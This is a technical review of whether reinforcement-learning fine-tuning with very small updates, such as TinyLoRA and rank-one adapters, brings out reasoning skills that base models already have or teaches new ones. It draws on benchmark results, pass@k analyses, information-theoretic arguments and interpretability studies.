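Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems with GRPO. The model went through the problems three times, writing four answers to each problem on every pass. An answer earned a reward only if its final result matched the reference answer exactly. For each update size, they tried seven learning rates, averaged the results over three random seeds, and kept the best. They also ran SFT on the same dataset.

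| Trained numbers | GSM8K score after RL | GSM8K score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

With reinforcement learning, training even one parameter added about four points, and training 10,000 parameters did no better than training 120. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

In a second experiment, they trained on 8,523 harder problems from the competition dataset MATH and tested on GSM8K and five other benchmarks: MATH-500 (500 competition problems), Minerva Math (undergraduate science and mathematics), OlympiadBench (olympiad problems), and the American school competitions AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The average score was 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% with full training. Training 13 numbers therefore gave about two-thirds of the gain from full training,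 and training 196 gave 87%.

But in the second experiment, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, not 76%. Training thirteen numbers raised its score to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points rather than 15.

### How good was the model before training?

Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully trained scores in the second experiment from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which ran RL on ten models that had only been pretrained. The scores match that paper's results for the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on all six tests, both before and after training. But Morris and colleagues list them under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a different model. Either the 13-number update also started from the pretrained model and the label is wrong, or the comparison mixes two starting models.

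An independent rerun suggests that the comparison mixes two models. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) applied TinyLoRA to ten models in more than 2,000 training runs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already scored about 91% on GSM8K before this fine-tuning, and GRPO with 1 to 16 trained parameters raised its average score by at most 0.4 points.

They also found that the untrained Instruct model averages between 48.4% and 51.4% on the six tests, depending on how it chooses its tokens. The 13-number model's average of 50.1% falls inside that range. Its MATH-500 score of 74.6% also falls inside the untrained Instruct model's range of 72.1% to 75.4%. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained 16 numbers in the pretrained model instead, it scored at most 67.7% on MATH-500. If Morris and colleagues did start from the Instruct model, the 13 numbers may have added very little to its average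 score.

This comparison is only rough. Kulkarni and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, while Morris and colleagues allowed about 3,000 in training on MATH. Kulkarni and colleagues also report Minerva Math scores more than ten points higher, although their shorter limit would suggest lower scores. They trained their larger models on hard MATH problems, so they did not repeat the GSM8K experiment.

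It is unclear why the Instruct model scored 76% in one laboratory and 91% in another. An unsuitable prompt could have lowered the score, as could an answer checker that rejects correct results in an unexpected format. In either case, the update would only have to change how the model responds to the prompt or formats its answers. Morris and colleagues report the same 76% for a smaller Qwen model with three billion weights, which may be a coincidence. The 95% score with 120 numbers is harder to explain in these ways, since it is about four points above even the 91% starting score. But the gain of 15 points from 13 numbers should not be used as evidence about reasoning until someone explains the 76% starting score.

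### Small updates and sampling

Small updates clearly improve the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, but how much depends on how the model chooses its tokens. In greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable next token. Sampling at temperature 1 instead draws each token at random from the model's predicted probabilities, so it occasionally picks an unlikely one, and a single bad pick can ruin a solution that may be hundreds of tokens long.

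Kulkarni and colleagues measured both. The table shows the pretrained model's scores after GRPO.

| Trained numbers | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, sampled | MATH-500, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9% | 88.0% | 43.5% | 64.0% |
| 4 | 71.8% | 86.7% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 88.5% | 57.8% | 67.7% |
| 256 | 80.5% | 88.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |

With 256 trained numbers, the sampled score rose by about 16 points on each test but stayed below the untrained model's greedy score, so switching the untrained model to greedy decoding would have helped more. The updates probably mostly made the model more likely to choose the tokens it already gave the highest probability. That takes little information, since lowering the temperature, a single number that controls how random the sampling is, has a similar effect.

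Larger updates raised scores more. A LoRA adapter with 81 million trained parameters raised the sampled MATH-500 score to 72.0%, eight points above the untrained model's greedy score. Zeng and colleagues raised the same model's score from 64.6% to 78.2% with full training. They tested untrained models with greedy decoding and trained models with sampling, which if anything understates their gains. Full training therefore improved the model beyond what better decoding alone did, and the smallest updates achieved only a little of that extra improvement.

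Other models show larger gains under greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on mathematical text, went from 68.8% to 79.4% on GSM8K with eight trained numbers. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained more, going from 41.5% to 68.8% with two trained numbers. The untrained 1.5B model often got stuck repeating itself, and changing its weights along one direction was enough to stop this. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute part of the gain to this fix.

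Those two numbers came from Bayesian optimisation rather than GRPO. Bayesian optimisation tries a setting of the numbers, counts how many of a batch of problems the model solves, and uses all the counts so far to choose the next setting. It could maximise the greedy score directly, whereas GRPO has to train on sampled answers. With two trained numbers and the same kind of adapter, GRPO gained only 3.0 points, so it did not find the larger gain that a two-number update could produce.

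### Qwen, Llama and contamination

Morris and colleagues give untrained scores from the matching model for the mathematics version of Qwen, so those results don't have the labelling problem. The model's six-test average was 37.2% before training, 43.7% with 196 trained numbers, 52.8% with 392 and 59.5% with full training. Training 196 numbers therefore achieved only 29% of the gain from full training, compared with the 87% reported for the Instruct model, while training 392 achieved 70%. The two models have the same architecture and number of weights, so differences in their earlier training probably matter, but the mixed baselines may also explain some of the gap.

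The gap between model families is wider. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models need roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same score. On GSM8K, Llama reached 85% with 500 trained parameters and barely improved with fewer than five. With 100 trained parameters, the three-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74% and the Llama model of the same size averaged 60%.

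Kulkarni and colleagues found an even smaller effect outside the Qwen family. Training up to four numbers with GRPO raised the sampled scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by less than two points. Full training has much more effect on some of these models. For example, Zeng and colleagues used it to raise Llama-3.1-8B from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K.

The choice of training problems may explain some of this. Kulkarni and colleagues trained these models on the harder MATH problems, and the untrained Llama, when sampled, solved only 5.4% of MATH-500. GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all four sampled answers are wrong. At a 5.4% success rate, at most one problem in five would get a correct answer in four tries, and probably fewer, because the training problems were harder than the test. Zeng and colleagues found that RL fails when the problems are too hard for the base model.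 Morris and colleagues trained Llama on the easier GSM8K problems, and updating a few hundred numbers was enough for a large gain.

Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that a model saw the test problems, or close copies, during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5's training on huge amounts of web text makes contamination likely on MATH-500, AMC and AIME. The paper examines why RL seemed to help Qwen2.5 on these tests even when the rewards were random or wrong, but seldom helped Llama in the same way. It proposes testing models on newly generated arithmetic problems of any chosen length, which pretraining can't have included.

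Contamination would make a small update look more impressive than it is. If the base model had memorised a solution but seldom reproduced it, an update would only need to make the model produce it more often. It would then be correct to infer from the small update that the base model already stored the necessary information, but that information would be the answers to particular problems, not a method for solving new ones.

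Contamination can't fully explain why small updates work, because Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning with a rank-one adapter on a Llama model. But such an adapter still has millions of trained parameters. The results with only a few dozen parameters rely much more on Qwen, so contamination is the greatest concern for them.

### Randomly chosen parameters

TinyLoRA takes its directions from the base model's strongest singular vectors, which might partly explain why it needs so few trainable parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) instead trains randomly chosen parameters and measures how much of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one they recover.

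Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and recovering 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. This pattern held across tasks, model families and model sizes, including for reasoning models. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take 1,600 bits, plus a random seed to specify which ones they are. So small updates can be effective without carefully chosen directions or a base model from the Qwen family.

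The share of the gap recovered follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so there is no natural point at which an update becomes large enough. For example, suppose the curve follows the logarithm of the number of parameters and passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000. Recovering 99% would then take about 130,000 parameters, thirteen times as many as recovering 95%. A paper that defines success as half the gain can therefore report an update a thousand times smaller than a paper that requires nearly all of it, even if both measured the same models.

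Measuring the share of a gap that is closed also makes the result depend on the starting score. If a pretrained model scores badly mostly because it answers in the wrong format, correcting the format will close much of the gap. The first half of the improvement may then be much simpler than the second, and may not involve any reasoning.

### Low-rank training of small reasoning models

The experiments so far started from models with at most modest training in long reasoning. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) started from a model of 1.5 billion weights that had already learned to imitate the long written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They trained LoRA adapters on it with RL, using two graphics processors. Their best model scored 43.33% on AIME 2024, and they estimated that it cost $9 to train and evaluate.

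In a retest of other models with the same software and settings, the base model scored 23.33%, so the gain was 20 points. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 20 points is six problems. The $9 covers only the best checkpoint of the best run, while all the experiments together cost $526. On a wider set of six tests, the base model averaged 41.2%. Earlier models that others had made by training all of its weights averaged between 41.6% and 48.7%, so full training had not improved this base model very much either.

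Wang and colleagues suggest that LoRA quickly teaches the model the reasoning format that earns reward, while leaving its knowledge mostly unchanged. This is plausible because imitation training had already taught their base model to write long solutions. But it also means that the small update covers only the last stage of training. An update measured from the original pretrained model would also include the imitation training and would be much larger.

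A later experiment seems to contradict the claim that RL needs little capacity. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained five models of up to 1.5 billion weights with RL for 24 hours on one graphics processor. Rank-8 adapters brought little improvement. With rank-256 adapters, a model that had already undergone extensive RL improved from 28.9% to 40.0% on AIME 2024. A general-purpose Qwen model improved on MATH-500 but not on the competition tests, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got worse on MATH-500.

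Slow learning is a more likely explanation for Khan and colleagues' results than the one they give, which is that low-rank adapters can't capture the changes that reasoning needs. A rank-8 adapter covering all the matrices of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model has about nine million trained numbers. The training set had 7,000 problems, with eight answers to each, so the reward for correct answers supplied at most 56,000 bits of information per pass. The adapter had room for far more than that. But the runs were short, often fewer than 300 steps, and the rank-8 adapters changed the models' behaviour much less in that time.

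Thinking Machines avoided this problem by choosing the best learning rate for each rank. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 problems, and adapters of different ranks improved at almost the same pace as full fine-tuning. With both methods, the models also began to check their own work and go back over mistakes. Rank 8 may well be too small for a fixed training recipe and a one-day budget, but this doesn't show that it is too small to add the capability.

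### Do larger models need smaller updates?

Morris and colleagues also measured the smallest update that brought Qwen2.5-Instruct models of different sizes to 95% of their best scores on GSM8K, and found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers. They suggest that models with a trillion weights might need only a handful of trained numbers for many tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues had found the same trend in much smaller models.

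The threshold exaggerates the trend, because a larger model usually starts closer to its best score. If the best score for the seven-billion-weight Instruct model is 95%, the threshold is 90.25%. Kulkarni and colleagues measured about 91% for this model without any training, which would already pass the threshold. Basing the threshold on the improvement rather than the final score would avoid this.

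Other results partly support the trend. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, training 16 numbers raised the sampled GSM8K score by 12.7 points in the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and by 6.2 points in the 1.5-billion-weight version, although the two models were trained on different problems. But across Morris and colleagues' six tests, 252 trained numbers recovered 80% of the gain in a three-billion-weight Instruct model, while 392 recovered only 70% in the larger mathematics model, so a model's earlier training can matter more than its size.

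Larger models might need smaller updates for at least two reasons. They may have already learned more that is useful for the task, leaving less for the update to add. They also have more and bigger matrices, so each TinyLoRA number changes more weights, and the pattern of those changes contains more detail from the base model. The trend in parameter counts does not show how much each reason contributes.

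### Why reinforcement learning needs less

In GRPO, each sampled answer to a problem gets a reward R, and training pushes the model towards or away from that answer in proportion to its advantage:

A = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards for answers to the same problem. If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

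The model wrote all four answers itself, so they contain no outside information about mathematics. Someone with the base model, the problems, the training code and the random seed could regenerate the answers, and would need only the list of rewards to repeat the training. Each reward is 0 or 1, so it carries at most one bit. The GSM8K experiment sampled four answers to each of 7,500 problems and repeated this three times, so its 90,000 rewards carried at most 90,000 bits.

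The true amount is lower, because a reward carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. When the model gets 91% of its answers right, each reward carries at most 0.44 bits on average. But this count leaves out the text of the problems, which also affects the update because it determines what the model practises.

SFT has to fit much more information. If a written solution has 100 tokens and each carries about one bit that the model could not predict, 7,500 solutions contain about 750,000 bits. Some of this is useful, such as the choice of the next calculation, but much of it is wording and layout. The SFT loss weights every token equally, so a small update may use up its few parameters on the style of the solutions.

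RL can separate habits that help the model answer correctly from habits that don't. Suppose half of the model's answers begin by restating the problem, with no effect on whether they are right. Restating the problem then appears equally often in rewarded and unrewarded answers, so over many samples the pushes towards it and away from it roughly cancel. A habit that does help, such as checking the units, appears more often in rewarded answers, so the pushes towards it add up. Morris and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for why RL works with so few trained parameters.

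Thinking Machines make a matching argument. They estimate that an RL episode (one sampled answer and its reward) provides a roughly constant number of bits however long the answer is, while SFT provides an amount that grows with the number of tokens. For answers thousands of tokens long, RL therefore provides about 1,000 times less information per token than SFT. By their estimate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits of reward from its 5.3 million training episodes. A low-rank adapter has more parameters than that, and they predict that training one could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's result.

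The prediction doesn't follow from the count alone. Someone could rebuild the update from the rewards only by repeating the whole RL run, and that run may produce changes that no low-rank adapter can express. An adapter that can hold 5.3 million bits can represent many updates, but the count doesn't guarantee that any of them is good. The experiments in which rank-one adapters matched full fine-tuning are better evidence for the prediction.

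The count also doesn't explain why 13 numbers would be enough. The limit of 90,000 bits is more than 400 times the 208 bits in that update. The argument explains why RL could need a smaller update than SFT, but for 208 bits to be enough, most of the information in the rewards must be repetitive, irrelevant or unnecessary for a good score. Whether it is depends on the base model. If random rewards improve Qwen2.5, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* recounts, some of its gains require no information from the rewards.

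The comparison between RL and SFT also changes both the use of a reward and the source of the text, since RL trained the model on its own answers while SFT used answers written by others. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on text the model wrote itself. Mukherjee and colleagues' results make this likely, since SFT on a model's own correct answers left most of the weights unchanged, as RL does. Running SFT that trains only 13 numbers on the model's own correct answers would help show whether the reward or the source of the text matters more.

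With RL, the base model scored 90% on GSM8K with fewer than 100 trained parameters, while SFT on the same model worked best with at least a million. The size of the update needed therefore depends on the training signal, the optimiser, the learning rate and the score that counts as success, as well as on the capability. If a small update were a sign of elicitation and a large one a sign of teaching, then RL elicited this capability and SFT taught it, even though both started from the same weights.

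## Did the base model already have the skill that the update improved?

Researchers can look for a skill in the base model without measuring the update. They can have the base model attempt each problem many times and see whether it ever succeeds, or look inside it for parts that the fine-tuned model uses.

### Many attempts at each problem

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

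pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers average pass@k over all the problems in a test, so one model can be ahead at k = 1 and behind at k = 256. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 and pass@256 are both 50%. Another model has a 1 in 20 chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude that RL makes a model find its existing solutions more often but does not give it new ones. For mathematics, their base models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, all with pretraining only. The RL-trained versions did better with one answer per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries per problem. On Minerva Math,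 the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 tries. On AIME 2024, the base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their RL-trained versions could.

Many of the RL-trained models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, where training could change every weight, so a very large update can leave the range of solvable problems unchanged or even narrow it. In contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained with SFT on the stronger model's solutions) kept a much higher pass@k than its base model as k increased. Whether a fine-tune extends the range may depend more on where its training text comes from than on how much it changes the weights.

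### Thirteen bits

Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability 0.0001. A batch of 1,024 samples has about a 10% chance of containing a correct answer, so an evaluator who drew one batch would probably conclude that the model couldn't solve the problem. If fine-tuning then raises the probability to 0.9, a correct answer becomes 9,000 times more likely, which is an increase in log-probability of about 13 bits (log₂ 9,000).

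About 13 bits are enough because they can record which random seed makes the base model answer correctly. If we run the model with seed 1, then seed 2, and so on until it gets the answer right, the first successful seed will typically be in the thousands or low tens of thousands, which takes about 13 bits to write down. Anyone with the base model could use that seed to reproduce the answer.

But a seed chosen in this way works for only one problem. If every problem needed its own 13 bits, the 208 bits of the 13-number update would be enough for about 16 problems and would not help with new ones. Suppose instead that the base model uses a good method on one attempt in 9,000, whatever the problem, and gets 90% of those attempts right. An update that made it always use the method would raise its score from 0.01% to 90% on all the problems, and would need the 13 bits only once. So if a very small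 update improves scores on many unseen problems, it must change something that those problems have in common.

By the same arithmetic, a 208-bit update could in principle select a method that the base model follows once in 2²⁰⁸ (about 4 × 10⁶²) attempts. That is too rare to observe by sampling, so a small update doesn't guarantee that the base model would succeed within any realistic number of tries.

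RL makes such an extreme case less likely, because it can reward only answers that the model samples. In the GSM8K experiment by Morris and colleagues, the model generated 90,000 answers, so a method that the base model used once in 9,000 attempts would have appeared about ten times even if training never made it more common. However, RL can also work in stages. It might first make a partial method common and then reward improvements to it, until the model uses a method that the base model would almost never have used.

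A language model gives every token some probability, so every possible answer has some chance of appearing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with astronomically many samples, even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, finding a particular 100-token solution this way would take about 10⁵¹¹ tries. Whether the base model already had a skill is therefore a matter of degree, and claiming that it did means little without stating how many attempts the model is allowed.

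The sampling budget should specify the number of samples, their maximum length, the prompt and the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues point out that their base models succeeded with 128 or 1,024 samples, each up to 16,384 tokens long. Their settings also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which ruled out some answers the models would otherwise have given occasionally.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

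AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that could do no mathematics and guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that correct answers reached by luck, through faulty reasoning, inflate the base models' pass@k. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. They applied it to the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B and an RL-trained version of the same model, using a smaller reasoning model to judge the written solutions. By this measure, RL improved the model at every k they tested, up to 1,024.

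They also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's samples contain correct reasoning, and 90% of these reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the rest. The average reward is then 0.26. Under GRPO, samples with correct reasoning get an average advantage of about +1.46 and the others about −0.36, so training favours correct reasoning although nobody checks it. But this calculation assumes that some samples already contain correct reasoning, so it doesn't explain how RL could create sound reasoning in a model that had none.

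Yue and colleagues had already checked whether the base model was just guessing. They read its solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. On AIME 2024, they found sound solutions to five of the six such problems that they could judge clearly. Base models also overtook RL-trained ones on programming problems, where an answer has to pass a set of tests and guessing seldom works. So although guessing exaggerates what base models can do on some mathematics tests, it doesn't account for the whole result. Wen and colleagues could also have underestimated the base model's ability if their automatic judge rejected sound but badly written solutions.

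Yue and colleagues also used perplexity to check whether the base model would be likely to write the RL-trained model's solutions. Perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ))

where T is the number of tokens and p(yₜ) is the probability that the base model gives to each token after the ones before it. Lower perplexity means that the base model finds the text more predictable. They took 16 solutions from each model to each of two AIME problems. The RL-trained model's solutions had perplexities like those of the base model's own more predictable solutions.

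An average over tokens can hide a decisive step that the base model would almost never take. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The test shows that the two models write similarly, but it is weak evidence that the base model would have found the key idea.

### Does longer or different training extend the range?

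Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the RL runs they studied were too short. ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged RL, reported that long training extends the set of problems a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL suggested that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the models could explore enough.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), longer training on mathematics alone did not help. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set with eight answers per problem. The table gives the model's average scores on OlympiadBench and Minerva Math.

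| Passes through the training set | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Chen and colleagues argue that the falling pass@256 hides some real gains. If one of eight answers to a problem is correct, the model's chance of solving it on each attempt is probably close to 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, so rare solutions to other problems can disappear. They found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. Some of the apparent gains could be luck, because a base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

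The researchers then updated the model only on problems where all eight of its answers were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. With no correct answers to reinforce, the updates only made the wrong ones less likely, which left more probability for answers the model had rarely given. The gain may therefore be better evidence that the base model could already produce correct solutions, but rarely did, than that RL taught it something new.

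Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, extended the range of problems that models could solve by adding text from a teacher model. They sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find problems at the edge of what the model could solve. They then trained the model on teacher solutions to 20 of these problems and ran ordinary RL, repeating the cycle three times. Across five models, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas RL alone lowered it by 0.5.

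About 60 teacher solutions per model were therefore enough to extend what these models could solve within 256 tries. Those solutions can't have included the answers to every newly solved problem, so the models must have learned or started to use something more general. The teacher had instructions to try several approaches and check its reasoning in its solutions. A base model might have already known how to do this but rarely done it, or it might have learned it from the examples.

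*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) is the most detailed test of what RL adds. It compares 20 RL-trained models with the models they started from, which had already learned to write long solutions, mostly by distillation. Yang divides each gain in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the gain from answering before the token limit, and reliability is the gain from getting more of the finished answers right. Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model got wrong in eight finished attempts, minus the same figure with the two models swapped. The subtraction matters because either model can miss a problem eight times by bad luck.

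Where the starting model often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from finishing more answers. Otherwise, the gain came mostly from greater reliability. Greater reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 121 cases in which only the RL-trained model had solved a physics problem. With 56 more samples, the starting model solved 87 of them. In another 22, the difference disappeared when the models answered again. In nine, the answers differed only in form, and three remained as real differences in physics.

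One of the 20 models was ProRL v2, a later product of the prolonged-training project. At its training limit of about 8,000 tokens, its whole gain on physics came from finishing its attempts within the limit. Its reach would have risen to 6.7 points if Yang had also counted problems that the starting model never solved but left unfinished in some attempts. The two counts correspond to different token budgets, since a longer limit might have let the starting model solve some of those problems.

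*Ring-Zero* (2026) found that a trillion-weight model's pass@1024 rose early in RL and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept rising. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in factual recall. RL-trained models were well ahead with up to 64 samples per question, but their advantage shrank as the number of samples approached 256.

These results don't settle the dispute, partly because the studies use different base models and budgets. But in mathematics, most of RL's gain appears to come from making a model finish more often and use its existing solutions more reliably. Some recipes also enable the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an emerging view that new behaviour is most likely on tasks near the limit of what the base model can do.

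### Combining skills

A model can do two things separately and still fail when a task requires both. For example, it might be able to reverse a word and to double each letter, but get the wrong result when asked to double the letters and then reverse the word. If RL fixes this, the model has reused two old skills, but the ability to chain them may be new.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. After a model had learned the separate skills of two tasks, RL on problems that combined the first task's skills also improved its performance on problems that combined the second task's skills, which it had not seen during RL. They report that ordinary next-token training on the same data did not have this effect.

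The transfer is evidence that the model learned a general method rather than a list of combinations. With 50 basic functions, there are 2,500 chains of two and more than 300 million chains of five, so no training set could cover them all. But a rule for chaining them can be short, roughly "apply the first function, write down the result, and apply the next function to it". An update could teach that rule with few bits, as in the earlier example of long multiplication.

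Pass@k can help distinguish a new ability to combine skills from an existing one that the model seldom used. A comment posted with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* states that the RL-trained model's lead at large k shrank on easy problems but widened on difficult ones. If the base model had only been less consistent, extra attempts should have closed the gap. However, a difference in consistency alone can also make the gap look large on long chains, because errors in the separate steps compound.

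Other experiments have found that RL doesn't always teach models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed on problems that required both. Their training included no combined problems, so the result doesn't contradict Yuan and colleagues, who trained on such problems in one task before testing on another. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on separate skills did not reliably teach models to combine them, whereas training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

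*Select and Improve* (2026) disagrees more directly with Yuan and colleagues. Its models had to solve chains of algebra problems, using each answer in the next problem. RL on chains of three to five problems worked if the earlier SFT data had included some two-problem chains. Without those, RL brought no improvement, even though the models could solve the individual problems. The paper concludes that SFT had started the models' ability to combine skills and RL only extended it.

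The difference may depend on how often the model chains two steps correctly before RL. If it succeeds on one attempt in 50, sampling eight answers per problem during RL will soon produce examples to reward, but if it succeeds on one in a million, sampling will probably produce none. The model has the same basic skills in both cases, so knowing that a base model has them isn't enough to predict whether RL will teach it to combine them.

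Research on tool use also suggests that the type of task matters. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a model with seven billion weights to look up information. RL increased the number of tasks the model could solve when each search depended on the previous result, while SFT on matched data reduced that number. The same RL did not help with pure reasoning problems. The paper attributes the gain to strategies that the base model already used occasionally. But it covers only one model and one search tool, with 200 training problems.

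### What a rank-one adapter responds to

Sampling can show that a base model sometimes succeeds, but not which of its internal parts the fine-tuned model uses. A rank-one adapter makes those parts easier to study. At each weight matrix, the adapter computes a single number for how strongly one direction is present in the input, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the output.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. They used 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, about ten million tokens in all. They adapted seven matrices in each of the model's 64 layers, so the adapter produces 448 numbers for each token. The last column of the table gives the share of full fine-tuning's gain that the adapter recovered.

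| Test | Base model | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, problems without figures | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapter is small compared with the model, but it has nearly ten million trained numbers, or more than 100 million bits at 16 bits each. That is enough to hold all the information in the training solutions, assuming about one bit per token. Those solutions came from a stronger model, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the adapter brought out skills the base model already had or added new ones.

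To find out what the adapter responds to, Ward and colleagues collected the passages that produced the largest values along each of its 448 directions, and had a language model describe what each set had in common. One direction responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. Another responded to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the numbers that mark positions in molecule names. The adapter's directions responded more often than the base model's neurons to mathematical symbols, problem instructions, final answers and phrases typical of reasoning.

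About 22% of the directions had one clear meaning. Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the 448 numbers as a mixture of a few features from a much longer list. It found about 2,000 features, and the language model classified 62% of them as having one clear meaning. These included hesitation ("Hmm"), the word "is" used to mean "equals", and the formula for the volume of a sphere.

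These findings suggest that the adapter reuses information the network already computes. Each part of the adapter can read only one direction, so it can't recognise a complicated pattern such as an algebraic equation unless earlier layers have already made that pattern easy to read. But the adapter also changes those earlier layers, so some of the information may come from the adapter itself. A response to the word "Wait" is weak evidence of a reasoning skill, because any language model has to represent which word it has just read. A more convincing test would run the same text through the unmodified base model and check whether the same directions respond the same way.

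Ward and colleagues also removed parts of the adapter to see which ones mattered. Without the parts on the attention layers, the model still scored higher than the base model. Without those on the MLP layers, it did badly, and on one of the three tests it scored below the base model. Much of the improvement therefore depends on changing how the model processes each position in the text. But this doesn't show how the parts work together to solve a problem, or whether the base model could already have used them in that way.

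### Steering the base model

Steering tests more directly whether an internal part is enough to produce a behaviour. An experimenter adds a chosen vector to the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, without changing its weights. If adding a "reconsider this step" vector made a base model check its work and correct its mistakes, the base model must already have had most of the machinery for checking.

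Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model with the directions they had found, but the results were inconclusive. The vectors had little visible effect until they were more than 50 times their normal size. The model then tended to write "Wait" again and again, but making a model write a word associated with reconsidering is much easier than making it reconsider well.

Image generation gives a clearer result. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small models to draw large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested them on small blue circles, which the models had never seen. Some of the five training runs learned to draw these from the ordinary input after about 8,000 steps, while others never did. When the researchers strengthened the part of the models' internal representation that stood for "blue", all five runs could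 draw small blue circles by about 6,000 steps.

The same intervention failed at earlier points in training, which shows that the added vector did not supply the whole ability. Park and colleagues conclude that the models first learned to vary colour and size separately, and only later learned to do so in response to an ordinary request. In a test with photographs of faces, a model never learned to draw women with hats in response to an ordinary request, but it could draw them when the researchers changed its internal representation.

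An experiment that steers a language model would need a similar control, since a steering vector can carry a lot of information. The Qwen model that Ward and colleagues used has activations 5,120 numbers wide. One vector for each of its 64 layers would contain about 330,000 numbers, or more than five million bits. Training those numbers would in effect train a set of biases, which could hold a short new method as well as switch on one the model already had. Testing the same vectors on an earlier checkpoint of the base model, or retraining them there, would help show how much the network itself contributed.

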